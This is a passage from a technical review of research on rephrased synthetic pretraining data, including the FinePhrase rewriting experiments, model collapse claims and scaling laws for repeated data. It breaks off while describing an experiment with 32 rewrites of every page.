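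Kang and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, partly because rewrites alone fall behind raw text as models grow. On the fitted curves, clean rewrites alone give a loss of 3.06 at 1 billion parameters, compared with 3.05 for raw text. At 3 billion, the losses are 2.89 and 2.86. That gap of 0.03 is real but small, and it widens to 0.11 only when the curves are extended to 200 billion parameters. The preprint extended them to 400 billion.

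The effect of model size differs between mixtures. Using 67% question-and-answer rewrites instead of 33% raises the loss by 0.01 at one billion parameters and by 0.04 at 3 billion. With clean rewrites, the increase stays at about 0.025. A mixture with one third textbooks gives a slightly higher loss than raw text at 100 million parameters and a slightly lower one at 200 million. Its advantage grows to about 0.07 at one billion parameters, stays there up to 3 billion, and shrinks only in the projection.

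A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens would also be unusual, with only a quarter of a token per parameter. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. A large model trained on so little text has capacity to spare and may need variety more than clean prose. The pattern may not hold when the amount of text grows with the model, and one later result went the other way. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which used a different kind of synthetic text, found that the best share rose with model size, from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, 25% was the highest share tried, so the best share could be higher.

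### The generator

To test whether a stronger generator writes better training text, Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages using the same prompts. They then trained about 200 one-billion-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, with synthetic text making up 0.5% to 20% of the data.

Rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter generator consistently gave a lower loss than those by the 3-billion one. This goes against the hope of Maini and colleagues that much smaller generators would be good enough. The 70-billion generator's question-and-answer rewrites were only about as good as the 8-billion one's, and its clean rewrites were consistently worse.

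Kang and colleagues suggest that the variety of a generator's output, its stylistic habits or the way it follows instructions may matter more than its size, but they didn't test these explanations. The runs were also short, with at most 1 billion rewritten tokens out of 5 billion, and these runs didn't include the 30% share that the team recommends. Still, the result fits other evidence. Pieler and colleagues found no clear relation between generator size and benefit, and Niklaus and colleagues suggest that a generator's later training can matter more than its parameter count.

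### A weak baseline and a single measure

All of these gains are relative to unfiltered web pages, which no serious developer would use alone. In the follow-up study, Ardalani and colleagues removed exact copies from lightly filtered Common Crawl text, which left 83% of it, and estimated that training on the remainder took a hundredth of the computation to reach the same loss. The factor of 100 is unreliable because it comes from extrapolated curves. Still, if removing duplicates can bring even a tenth of that gain, a simple filter could achieve some of what rewriting does on raw Common Crawl. In Pieler and colleagues' experiments, rewriting brought no gain once the source pages were good enough.

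The study measures only loss, and its test collections may favour rephrased training data because they are mostly edited English, which a clean rewrite resembles more than a raw web page does. WRAP had sharply lowered perplexity on the Pile but slightly raised it on C4, its own source corpus, and the study's published averages don't separate these two effects. Kang and colleagues list the lack of benchmark results, human evaluation and tests on specialised tasks among their limitations.

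In the follow-up, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl and found that the version with the lowest loss in small experiments was often not the best in larger ones. Mixtures of raw and rewritten text still beat either alone, but the best proportion shifted with the amount of computation. Developers who adopt the 30% figure, which came from models of at most one billion parameters, are therefore relying on the kind of small experiment that Ardalani and colleagues warn about.

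### Word frequencies

Mixing may help because rewrites bring the training text closer to the test text. Kang and colleagues looked for this effect in a simple statistic, how often each token occurs.

They compared the tokens in raw Common Crawl, the clean rewrites, the question-and-answer rewrites, the textbooks and the test collections. The rewrites used a slightly narrower set of tokens than web text does, and the test text covered more of the vocabulary than any of the training texts. The team measured the distance between two sets of token frequencies with the KL divergence. Here it is the extra loss of a model that guesses tokens by frequency alone and has learned those frequencies from the training text instead of the test text. By this measure, raw Common Crawl was closer to the test text than the textbooks or either kind of rewrite.

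Mixtures with about 30% rewrites beat raw Common Crawl, which would have been expected to win if vocabulary coverage or similarity to the test text decided the outcome. Kang and colleagues conclude that a more complicated trade-off between diversity and quality is at work, which is a fair description of the puzzle but explains little. Token counts ignore word order, so they can't measure any effect rewriting has on the coherence of a sentence or the order of an argument.

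In the counts, every training text lacked some tokens that the test text used, such as particular Danish and Turkish words. Models had a high loss wherever those tokens appeared. Kang and colleagues take this as a reason to mix sources, since no single source covers everything. In raw Common Crawl, one of the underrepresented tokens was the full stop followed by a blank line, which ends a paragraph. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of raw text had a high loss on that token.

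Part of the gain from rewrites may therefore come from formatting alone. If one test token in 200 were a paragraph break and the raw-text model's loss on it were 10 higher, that would add 0.05 to the average loss, about a fifth of the 0.27 gap between raw text and the best mixture. Kang and colleagues judge that such token effects are too small to change their main results, and the rolling average of the loss in their example stayed stable. But they don't report how much of the gap remains when paragraph breaks are left out.

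### Collapse in a single round

Theorists have argued that model collapse can begin in the first round of training on model output, even when as little as 1% of the text is synthetic. Kang and colleagues present their results as evidence against applying this claim to all synthetic data. They point out that the theory rests on simplified models, such as regression, and on small language experiments, one of which trained a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories. In their runs, they saw no sign of degradation from rephrased text, but training on text generated from scratch did produce the patterns the theory predicts.

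The measured evidence for rephrased text is strong. When rewrites made up one third of the training text, loss was lower than with raw text alone throughout the tested range, and it kept falling up to 200 billion tokens. The benefit of the rewrites outweighed any harm from reduced vocabulary, at least on average loss.

Kang and colleagues also fitted a formula in both model size and amount of text to about 700 runs, and report that every mixture with synthetic text has a lower floor than raw text alone. This evidence is much shakier, partly because the paper ranks the floors inconsistently. In one sentence, question-and-answer rewrites alone are the only exception that fails to beat raw text, but a few lines later they are second-worst and raw text is worst. The same fit also gives textbooks alone a lower floor than raw text, although textbooks have by far the highest floor in both of the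 simpler fits.

The follow-up study by Ardalani and colleagues weakens the argument further. They fitted the same formula to models trained on question-and-answer mixtures and found floors of 1.41 with one third rewrites, 1.53 with two thirds, and 1.42 with raw text alone. The formula often can't estimate the floor reliably when training and test text differ. Across 299 pairs of training and test sets, 59% of the fits put the floor below 0.1, which would mean a large enough model could predict the text almost perfectly. The problem was worst for code, foreign languages and academic papers, and mild for books and ordinary web text.

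The textbook results may not be evidence of collapse either. Textbooks on topics from random web pages differ in style and subject from the books, patents and court opinions used as tests, so a model trained only on them would do badly even if the textbooks were perfect. When textbooks made up one third of the training data, the loss was higher than with raw text in short runs but lower in long ones, by 0.09 after 100 billion tokens. If the synthetic text were doing lasting damage, more training on the same mixture should have made the results worse relative to raw text.

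The experiment also differs from the situation that worries the theorists. The new models could pick up some of Mistral-7B's knowledge from the rewrites, so they were not limited to what an earlier model of their own kind had learned. None of the models trained in the study wrote training text for another, and Kang and colleagues list the effects of repeated rounds of training on model-written text among the things they didn't investigate.

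## FinePhrase: which formats and which rewriting models work

Kang and colleagues varied the share of rewrites, but they used only two rewriting styles and started from unfiltered pages. Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, usually kept the share at one half and varied the prompt, the rewriting model, the source pages and the raw text mixed in. They generated over a trillion tokens for these experiments, reported the results in April 2026, and released FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens made with the best recipe. Mathematics problems, tables and question-and-answer formats worked best, and a rewriting model with one to two billion parameters was enough. But most of the gain came from two of the twelve tests.

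### The standard recipe

The source pages came from FineWeb-Edu, whose developers used a classifier to score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The researchers took the pages that scored 4 or 5 and named this set FineWeb-HQ. In the default setup, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, rewrote these pages to produce about 10.5 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on the rewrites and an equal amount of raw FineWeb-HQ text, 21 billion tokens in all. If an instruction produced too little text, they repeated some of that text.

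The FinePhrase study scored each model on twelve tests in six groups, with three worked examples before each question, and averaged the six group scores. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. On HellaSwag, for example, guessing among the four options would get 25% right, but every model scored below 10.

The researchers compared everything with DCLM, the best of four raw web corpora, which shows whether rewriting one corpus beats switching to a better one. Raw FineWeb-HQ is a better baseline for measuring what the rewrites themselves add.

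### Twelve instructions compared

Gemma 3 1B generated all the rewrites in this table, and each model trained on an equal mixture of rewrites and raw FineWeb-HQ. Eight of the instructions come from earlier projects: Nemotron-CC, a large rephrased web dataset from NVIDIA; BeyondWeb; and REWIRE, which used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages that quality filters had discarded.

| What the generator writes | Origin | Average score |
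| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics problem with worked solution | FinePhrase | 15.31 |
| Table, then one question and answer | FinePhrase | 14.83 |
| Varied questions with answers | Nemotron-CC | 14.58 |
| List of frequently asked questions (FAQ) | FinePhrase | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | FinePhrase | 14.30 |
| *Raw DCLM, no rewrites* | | *13.77* |
| Continuation of the page | BeyondWeb | 13.73 |
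| Improved page, after planning by an imagined expert | REWIRE | 13.72 |
| Condensed version | Nemotron-CC | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | Nemotron-CC | 13.14 |
| List of key facts | Nemotron-CC | 13.11 |
| Summary | BeyondWeb | 13.01 |
| *Raw FineWeb-HQ, no rewrites* | | *11.82* |
| Textbook-style passage | Nemotron-CC | 11.81 |

The plain paraphrases all scored below DCLM. The Wikipedia-style instruction is nearly the same as WRAP's, which also gave about the same benchmark accuracy as raw C4. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most ways of rephrasing add little beyond a well-chosen web corpus. But every plain paraphrase except the textbook-style passage beat the raw pages it came from, usually by more than a point.

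Hugging Face reports in its post about the project that the team designed nine formats and chose the four new ones in the table from these. The other five (articles, commentaries, discussions, explanations and narratives) scored at or below DCLM. Because the team chose the four using the same twelve tests, the scores of these four are probably slightly too high.

For each of the five instructions that beat DCLM, at least nine-tenths of the lead comes from two tests: the easier part of the ARC science questions, and SQuAD v2, in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers questions about it. The mathematics-problem format, for instance, raised the SQuAD v2 score from 42.56 to 53.81, which accounts for about 60% of its lead. It was also the only format that noticeably improved GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, with a gain of 1.5 points.

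### What the raw half contributes

In every format, training on rewrites alone gave lower scores than training on rewrites mixed with raw text. The gap was largest for tutorials, at about two points, and smallest for mathematics problems (15.20 without raw text, 15.31 with it). Tables scored 13.74 without raw text and 14.83 with it, and FAQs scored 13.12 and 14.45. Much of the improvement from adding raw text was on tests of everyday knowledge, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an ordinary scene, and PIQA, which asks about practical physical tasks.

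Even the mixtures lost to DCLM on these two tests. Niklaus and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between synthetic and web text, and Hugging Face writes that rephrasing destroys commonsense signal. Their detailed scores point to a different cause:

| Training text | HellaSwag | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw DCLM | 9.25 | 7.42 |
| Raw FineWeb-HQ | 7.51 | 5.73 |
| FineWeb-HQ with rewrites, four formats | 7.38–7.71 | 5.94–6.11 |
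| Rewrites of FineWeb-HQ only, four formats | 6.05–6.99 | 5.02–5.76 |
| Raw DCLM with tutorials from FineWeb-HQ | 8.87 | 7.28 |

The mixtures did about as well as the raw pages they were made from. They scored below DCLM mainly because FineWeb-HQ is weak on these tests. This weakness is probably because choosing educational pages removes a lot of writing about ordinary life. Training on the pages with the lowest educational scores, 0 or 1, gave 8.95 on HellaSwag but far worse results overall. Mixing FineWeb-HQ tutorials with raw DCLM instead of raw FineWeb-HQ closed most of the gap, but the average score hardly changed, at 14.32, because reading comprehension fell a little.

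The choice of raw text to mix with the tutorials matters a great deal. In one experiment, replacing half of the FineWeb-HQ text with tutorials made from the lowest-scoring pages raised the average from 11.82 to 12.99. Mixing the same tutorials with the low-scoring pages themselves gave an average of only 9.63.

Rewriting also helps less when the raw corpus is already strong. Tutorials made from DCLM and mixed with DCLM scored 13.69, slightly below raw DCLM. Roberts and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the released FinePhrase rewrites by held-out loss. The estimated best share of rewrites was about 8% when the raw text was DCLM, compared with about a third when it was FineWeb-Edu. In Pieler and colleagues' experiments, rewriting gave no benefit when the raw corpus was FineWeb-Edu.

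### How large the generator has to be

Niklaus and colleagues had five sizes of Gemma 3 write mathematics problems from the same pages. The score rose from 13.80 with the 270-million-parameter generator to 15.31 with the 1-billion one. It was slightly lower with the larger generators, at 15.06 for 4 billion, 14.68 for 12 billion and 14.76 for 27 billion. When SmolLM2, Hugging Face's family of small models, wrote tutorials, the score was 12.69 at 135 million parameters, 14.45 at 360 million and 15.88 at 1.7 billion, the largest size available.

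To test whether larger models learn more from a better generator's text, the team repeated the Gemma experiment, training models with 0.5, 2.9 and 6.2 billion parameters. For the two larger models, text from the 12-billion-parameter generator beat text from the 1-billion one by only 0.43 and 0.21 points, and text from the 27-billion one was slightly worse than text from the 1-billion one both times.

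The exception was REWIRE's instruction, which tells the generator to imagine the best expert for the task, write out that expert's reasoning and plan, and then produce an improved page between special markers. With this instruction, the 1-billion-parameter generator scored 13.73 and the 4-billion one 14.58, with no further gain at 12 or 27 billion. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with so many steps.

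These results conflict with REWIRE, which used Llama 3.3 70B on the argument that repairing poor pages takes a large model. To test this, FinePhrase compared Gemma 3 1B and 12B on the lowest-scoring pages. The 12B model did better on tutorials (13.43 vs. 12.99) but worse on FAQs (13.28 vs. 14.39), summaries and continuations. So a large generator isn't generally needed, even for poor pages. But the experiment left out REWIRE's own instruction, the one that benefits from a larger generator, and tested no model close to 70 billion parameters. REWIRE's combination of poor pages, an elaborate instruction and a very large model could still help, but it would have to help a lot to justify the compute.

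Other studies put the threshold somewhat higher. Kang and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger rewriting model levelled off at 8 billion parameters. According to Roberts and colleagues, DatologyAI found that it levels off near 3 billion in much longer training runs. Hugging Face also cites SwallowMath-v2, a dataset of rewritten mathematics, which gained nothing when the rewriting model grew from 30 billion to 235 billion parameters. The studies differ in their instructions and tests, and 1 billion parameters may be enough for a simple change of format but not for a faithful rewrite of a long article. But none found a reliable benefit beyond about 8 billion.

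### Obedient generators and template collapse

The generator's model family mattered more than its size, as Pieler and colleagues also found. Niklaus and colleagues compared six generators of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters across the four new formats. SmolLM2 had the highest average, 16.55, and Qwen 3 the lowest, 14.49, although both have 1.7 billion parameters.

The result was surprising because Qwen 3 follows instructions much better. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics rewrites, every Qwen 3 output had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Some of SmolLM2's outputs were fragments, including one that read only "Areas Where We Service". Given a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, SmolLM2 asked who he was and gave a short biography as the "solution", with no calculation.

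The researchers attribute Qwen 3's low score to template collapse, in which a generator gives its outputs such a uniform structure that the new model learns little from each additional one. They then examined 10,000 mathematics rewrites from each generator. This table sets the results beside the training scores, which are averages over all four formats:

| Generator | Average score | Different openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Equations that are correct |
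| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 3,733 | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 7,619 | 78.9% |

Only the top and bottom rows fit the explanation. Falcon 3 had the second-fewest openings and the second-best score. Gemma 3 had nearly as many openings as SmolLM2 but scored almost two points lower, barely above Qwen 3. The researchers also measured how varied the outputs were in meaning and found a statistically significant but weak correlation (−0.29) between rigid formatting and training scores.

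Counting openings is also a crude measure, because it covers only the first ten characters. A FinePhrase rewrite averages 360 tokens, and a label such as "Problem:" takes up two or three of them. If the rest of each output varied, seeing the label thousands of times would do very little harm to the model being trained. Significant harm would have to come from repetition later in the text, such as the same kinds of problem or the same order of steps.

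Niklaus and colleagues offer another explanation for SmolLM2's success, unrelated to variety: its developers had included rewriting tasks in its instruction training. About half of its lead over the average of the other generators comes from SQuAD v2. SmolLM2 tends to turn a mathematics instruction into an ordinary question about the page, which may have helped there because SQuAD v2 tests something similar. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that how well a generator follows instructions, or how often its arithmetic is right, poorly predicts how useful its text is for training a small model.

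Scoring rewrites with a classifier can't replace training models on them. Hugging Face found essentially no correlation (−0.08) between the rewrites' educational scores and the performance of models trained on them. The classifier gave lower scores to tables and FAQs, although these were among the best formats. Scores from the classifier behind DCLM correlated better with performance, at 0.56, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

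### What the dataset cost

The FinePhrase team used SmolLM2 1.7B to rewrite FineWeb pages in all four new formats, producing 1.35 billion rewrites, or 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours on H100 graphics processors. REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours, roughly 30 times as long per token. At the $3 an hour that Hugging Face uses in its own estimates, FinePhrase would have cost about $44,000 and REWIRE about $1.06 million.

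Generator size explains nearly all of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B has 41 times as many parameters as SmolLM2 1.7B, and the number of operations per token grows in proportion. FinePhrase also used speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This suits rewriting because much of the output repeats words from the source. The comparison uses REWIRE's reported hours, so differences in hardware and software may account for some of the gap.

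Individual experiments took from 8 days of processor time, for tables written by SmolLM2, to over 15 months, for Gemma 3 27B with REWIRE's instruction. The SmolLM2 tables also gave much better results than the REWIRE rewrites. The table portion of FinePhrase, mixed equally with raw FineWeb-HQ, scored 17.18, which is 3.41 points above DCLM.

### The best share depends on the test

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the share of rewrites from 10% to 90%, using SmolLM2 as the rewriting model. The average score across the four formats was 15.1 with 10% rewrites, 15.8 with 30%, and 16.4 with the default 50%. From 60% to 90% it stayed between 16.7 and 16.8. The best shares were at least twice the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend.

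The two studies used different rewrites and source pages, but the choice of test seems to matter most. Roberts and colleagues used only FinePhrase rewrites and still found both answers. The best share of rewritten text was about a third for loss on Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text, and about three quarters for loss on the correct answers to three question-answering tests. For ordinary web pages from C4 and for Wikipedia, the estimated best share was zero at every training budget in their main experiments.

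Their largest models had 22 billion parameters and were trained on 76 billion tokens. When rewrites made up 32% of the training text, the average loss on Paloma fell from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. A third of that improvement came from one of Paloma's 16 sources, a collection of computer code. On C4 pages the loss was practically unchanged, at 0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them.

The effect on accuracy was even smaller. On the three question-answering tests, ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, the model trained on raw text alone got 61.9% right, compared with 62.2% for 32% rewrites, 62.0% for half rewrites and 59.4% for rewrites alone. The half-and-half model repeated the pattern from the FinePhrase experiments, gaining 3.3 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and losing 1.3 on HellaSwag. It gave correct answers clearly higher probability, but this rarely changed which option it chose. These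 tests did not include SQuAD v2, where FinePhrase had gained most.

### Better text or a familiar format

Three of the four FinePhrase formats consist of questions and answers or end with them, and so do most of the tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the question-and-answer layout, as Maini and colleagues suggested for WRAP.

Comparing the twelve instructions gives a rough estimate of how much the question format matters. The four formats that include questions averaged 14.8, the eight that do not averaged 13.2, and the raw pages scored 11.8. So the formats without questions achieved about half of the gain over the raw pages. The other half could come from the questions or from something else the four formats share, such as making the reasoning explicit.

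Tutorials are further evidence that format is not everything. They contain no questions, and a model trained on them alone scored 33.88 on SQuAD v2, compared with 34.54 for one trained on raw pages. A model trained on both scored 45.49, which familiarity with the test's layout can't easily explain. The gain from mathematics problems looks more like an effect of format, since models trained on them scored about 54 on the same test with or without raw text.

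The three worked examples before each question should also reduce the advantage of already knowing the layout. A stronger control would be to fine-tune every model on the same conversations and then test again, as Pieler and colleagues did with mixed results. Niklaus and colleagues tested only pre-trained models.

The contamination audit checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text. The team flagged any document that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test item. They found 735 such documents per billion tokens in the rewrites and 841 in the raw FineWeb-HQ pages, so rewriting did not add copied test material. DCLM had only 365, about half as many as the rewrites, which slightly weakens the comparison with DCLM. More than 80% of the matches were with MMLU, HellaSwag and a test of questions about tables, so copying is unlikely to explain the largest gain, which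 was on SQuAD v2. Because the generator's purpose is to reword text, it may also have reworded test questions, which this search cannot find.

### How far the small experiments reach

Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run each. To measure how much results vary by chance, the team trained 72 more models with different starting weights and document orders, at four sizes from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters. Half trained on raw FineWeb-HQ and half on an equal mixture of FineWeb-HQ and SmolLM2's tables. The mixture scored 4.7 to 5.2 points higher at every size, while runs on the same text typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

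That leaves no doubt that the tables help on these tests, and the 3.41-point lead over DCLM is also far too large to be chance. Smaller gaps, such as the 0.25 points between tables and Nemotron-CC's questions or the 0.15 between FAQs and tutorials, could easily reverse in a second run. Moving from the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma generator lowered the score by 0.55 points, which is not much more than the normal variation. That result supports the view that a larger generator doesn't help, but not that it does harm.

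Every model trained on only 21 billion tokens. For the largest, with 6.2 billion parameters, that is about 3.4 tokens per parameter, far fewer than a developer would normally use. At this length, good raw text is plentiful and any one page has little time to become stale. Ardalani and colleagues found that the corpus that does best in small experiments is often the wrong choice for larger ones. That concern applies here too, and Roberts and colleagues' tiny accuracy gains in a run nearly four times as long are a reason to take it seriously.

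The short runs may also understate the value of variety. Hugging Face reports that mixing several formats, several generators, or both did no better than the best single combination, and that the scores averaged out. Its researchers suspect that variety would help in longer runs, where a model has time to learn all it can from one format, but they did not test this.

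## Repeating a small corpus versus rephrasing it

When good raw text is plentiful, as it was in the FinePhrase experiments, developers can use fresh pages. Once the good text in a language or subject runs out, they can train on the same pages again, or have a generator rewrite the pages and train on both versions. Which works better depends heavily on how well researchers tune the repetition. In the most careful test so far, adding 32 rewrites of every page helped about as much as having 50% more real text, on top of the gain from repetition.

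### A small part repeated many times

Most developers of early large language models meant to use each page once, but some pages recurred because deduplication missed copies or because developers wanted extra weight on good sources such as Wikipedia. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured the effect of this repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were fresh and 10% were copies of a much smaller set of pages. They varied the size of that set, and so the number of times each page was repeated.

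Repetition did little harm with a few copies or many thousands, and the most harm in between. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when 0.1% of its data appeared about 100 times. Its loss on new text rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model, although 90% of its training text was fresh. Its loss on the repeated pages was approaching zero, so it had memorised them. The researchers suspect that memorising them took up a large part of its capacity. With many thousands of copies, the repeated set is tiny, so memorising it presumably takes little capacity.

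The repeated data hurt some abilities more than others. One test used the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book copied eleven times in a row, which a model normally soon learns to predict. When repeats made up 3% of the training data and were copied the number of times that did the most harm, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, but their loss on ordinary text was no worse than that of models 13% smaller. The repeats also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

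Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that two copies could harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That estimate assumed 100 billion training tokens, far fewer than such models get, and they expected the real damage to be milder. Their experiment also repeated data unevenly, with a few pages appearing a hundred times and the rest once. Repeating all the data equally often turned out to be much safer.

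### What an epoch is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole corpus. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, on subsets of C4. In one comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion. They also found no significant difference on 19 language tasks for up to about four epochs.

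They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text, the effective data D′:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* is a constant fitted to the training runs. The formula assumes that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, and the exponential closely approximates its sum. The fitted R\* is 15.39, which means each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

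Four epochs repeat the data three times, so R is 3. Then 1 − e^(−3/15.39) is 0.177, and multiplying by 15.39 gives 2.73. Adding the first pass makes four epochs worth 3.73 passes over fresh text. For forty epochs, R is 39, the same expression gives 0.921, and the total is 15.2. The fortieth epoch adds only about 8% of a fresh pass. The total can't exceed 1 + R\*, or 16.4, however long the training.

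The constant is less certain than its decimals suggest. Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same kind of discount to surplus parameters, on the reasoning that a model far too large for its data wastes some of its size. When they discounted only the repeated data, R\* came out at 2.92, and the formula fitted the 182 runs almost as well (it explained 74% of the variation instead of 78%). The two constants give very different values for heavy repetition:

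| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes, R\* = 15.39 | Worth in fresh passes, R\* = 2.92 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 3.9 |

Under either version, the first few repeats are worth almost as much as new text, but forty epochs could be worth anywhere from four to fifteen epochs of new text.

Another weakness of the formula, which matters more for the comparison with rephrasing, is that it allows extra epochs to become useless but never harmful. In practice a model can overfit, getting better at its training text while getting worse at new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs, for example at 44 epochs, and left such outliers out of the fit. They expected that suitable regularisation (measures that discourage memorising) could prevent it.

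### When more epochs do harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the discount with a penalty. In the simplest version of their formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

a repeated token counts as much as a fresh one in the third term. The last term then adds a cost that grows with the number of repeats R and with the number of parameters N per distinct token. P is a single fitted constant. This form fitted their several hundred models much better than the effective-data formula did, and it also did better on the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues.

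The two formulas give opposite advice on how to use more computation. Muennighoff and colleagues had favoured smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested the advice by training the recommended models. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the effective-data formula led to a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The penalty formula led to a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which reached 17.7. The worst result came from the formula that ignores overfitting and treats every token as new. It led to a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs, which reached 20.4. With half the computation, the same formula had led to a smaller model that reached 19.0.

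Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided fitted formulas where they could. For each of five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, they trained models for one epoch on different amounts of text, then looked up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Its value fell in later epochs, and fell fastest when the model got few training tokens per parameter. It dropped to half that of a fresh token after four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same pages, a result that no effective-data formula can represent.

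On a fixed corpus, larger models reached their best loss after fewer epochs, about 15 at 127 million parameters but only 4 at 2 billion. When the corpus grew along with the model, the best number of epochs barely changed. This explains much of the disagreement in earlier work, where some researchers had fixed the corpus and others had scaled it. Chai and Xiong also found that training on one portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte at the same number of epochs. Concentrating the repeats on fewer pages also raised the loss, consistent with what Hernandez and colleagues had seen.

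The 2026 results still conflict on how large a model a small corpus can support. Chai and Xiong estimate from their fits that training on 500 million distinct tokens gives the lowest loss at about 164 million parameters and five epochs, and that any further computation within their range raises the loss. Lovelace and colleagues, using the same amount of text, kept getting better results as they increased model size up to 2.2 billion parameters. The two studies used different text, optimisers and other settings, so the limit probably depends on the training recipe as much as on the corpus.

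### Getting more out of the same pages

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues looked for the best way to train a model with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of DCLM web text. They started with ordinary settings. Training for too many epochs or using too many parameters raised the loss, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best loss with these settings was 3.75.

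Kim and colleagues next tuned the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter towards zero at each step, so that parameters stay large only where the training text keeps supporting them. The usual value is 0.1, but the best value was 1.6 for a 300-million-parameter model and 3.2 for the two largest. With this change, larger models were always better. The 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57 after 16 epochs, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They estimated that this limit corresponds to 2.29 times the data efficiency of the ordinary recipe, while the largest model they trained reached 2.09 times. Lovelace and colleagues later measured the same effect in their own formula, where raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant by about 70%.

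Ensembling helped even more. It averages the predictions of several models trained on the same pages, each from a different random start and with the pages in a different order. Eight 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of 3.32, well below the projected limit for a single model of any size. The best members of a large ensemble were somewhat overfitted, having trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would suit a single model. For infinitely many infinitely large models, the projected loss is 3.17 and the projected data efficiency is 5.17, but these figures rest on one extrapolation built on another. The team also trained five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which reached a data efficiency of 3.75 as an ensemble.

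Running an ensemble of eight takes eight times as much compute, so the researchers also distilled it into one model. They had the ensemble generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on this text mixed with the 200 million real tokens. The new model reached 3.36. When a single 300-million-parameter model wrote the extra text for a successor of the same size, the successor still reached about 3.43. Every fact in this synthetic text came from the same 200 million tokens, so the gain can't come from outside knowledge. In studies of rephrasing, too, a generator's text could help for reasons unrelated to rewriting web pages.

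Researchers have also tried corrupting the input at random during training, which takes much less compute. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports results on a tiny corpus of 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. A 134-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss, 4.97, after about five epochs, and by 32 epochs its loss had risen to 7.80. With some tokens replaced at random, the lowest loss was 4.84 and the final loss was 6.42, so the corruption delayed overfitting but did not prevent it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points to the related finding that diffusion language models, which learn by restoring corrupted text, withstand repetition markedly better than models that predict the next token.

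### Thirty-two rewrites of every page

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues tested rephrasing against this stronger kind of repetition. Their corpus was 164,000 DCLM pages, again about 200 million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote every page up to 32 times with one prompt, which asked for an article with the same content in Wikipedia-like English. Rewrites of the same page differed only because of random sampling. The pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708.

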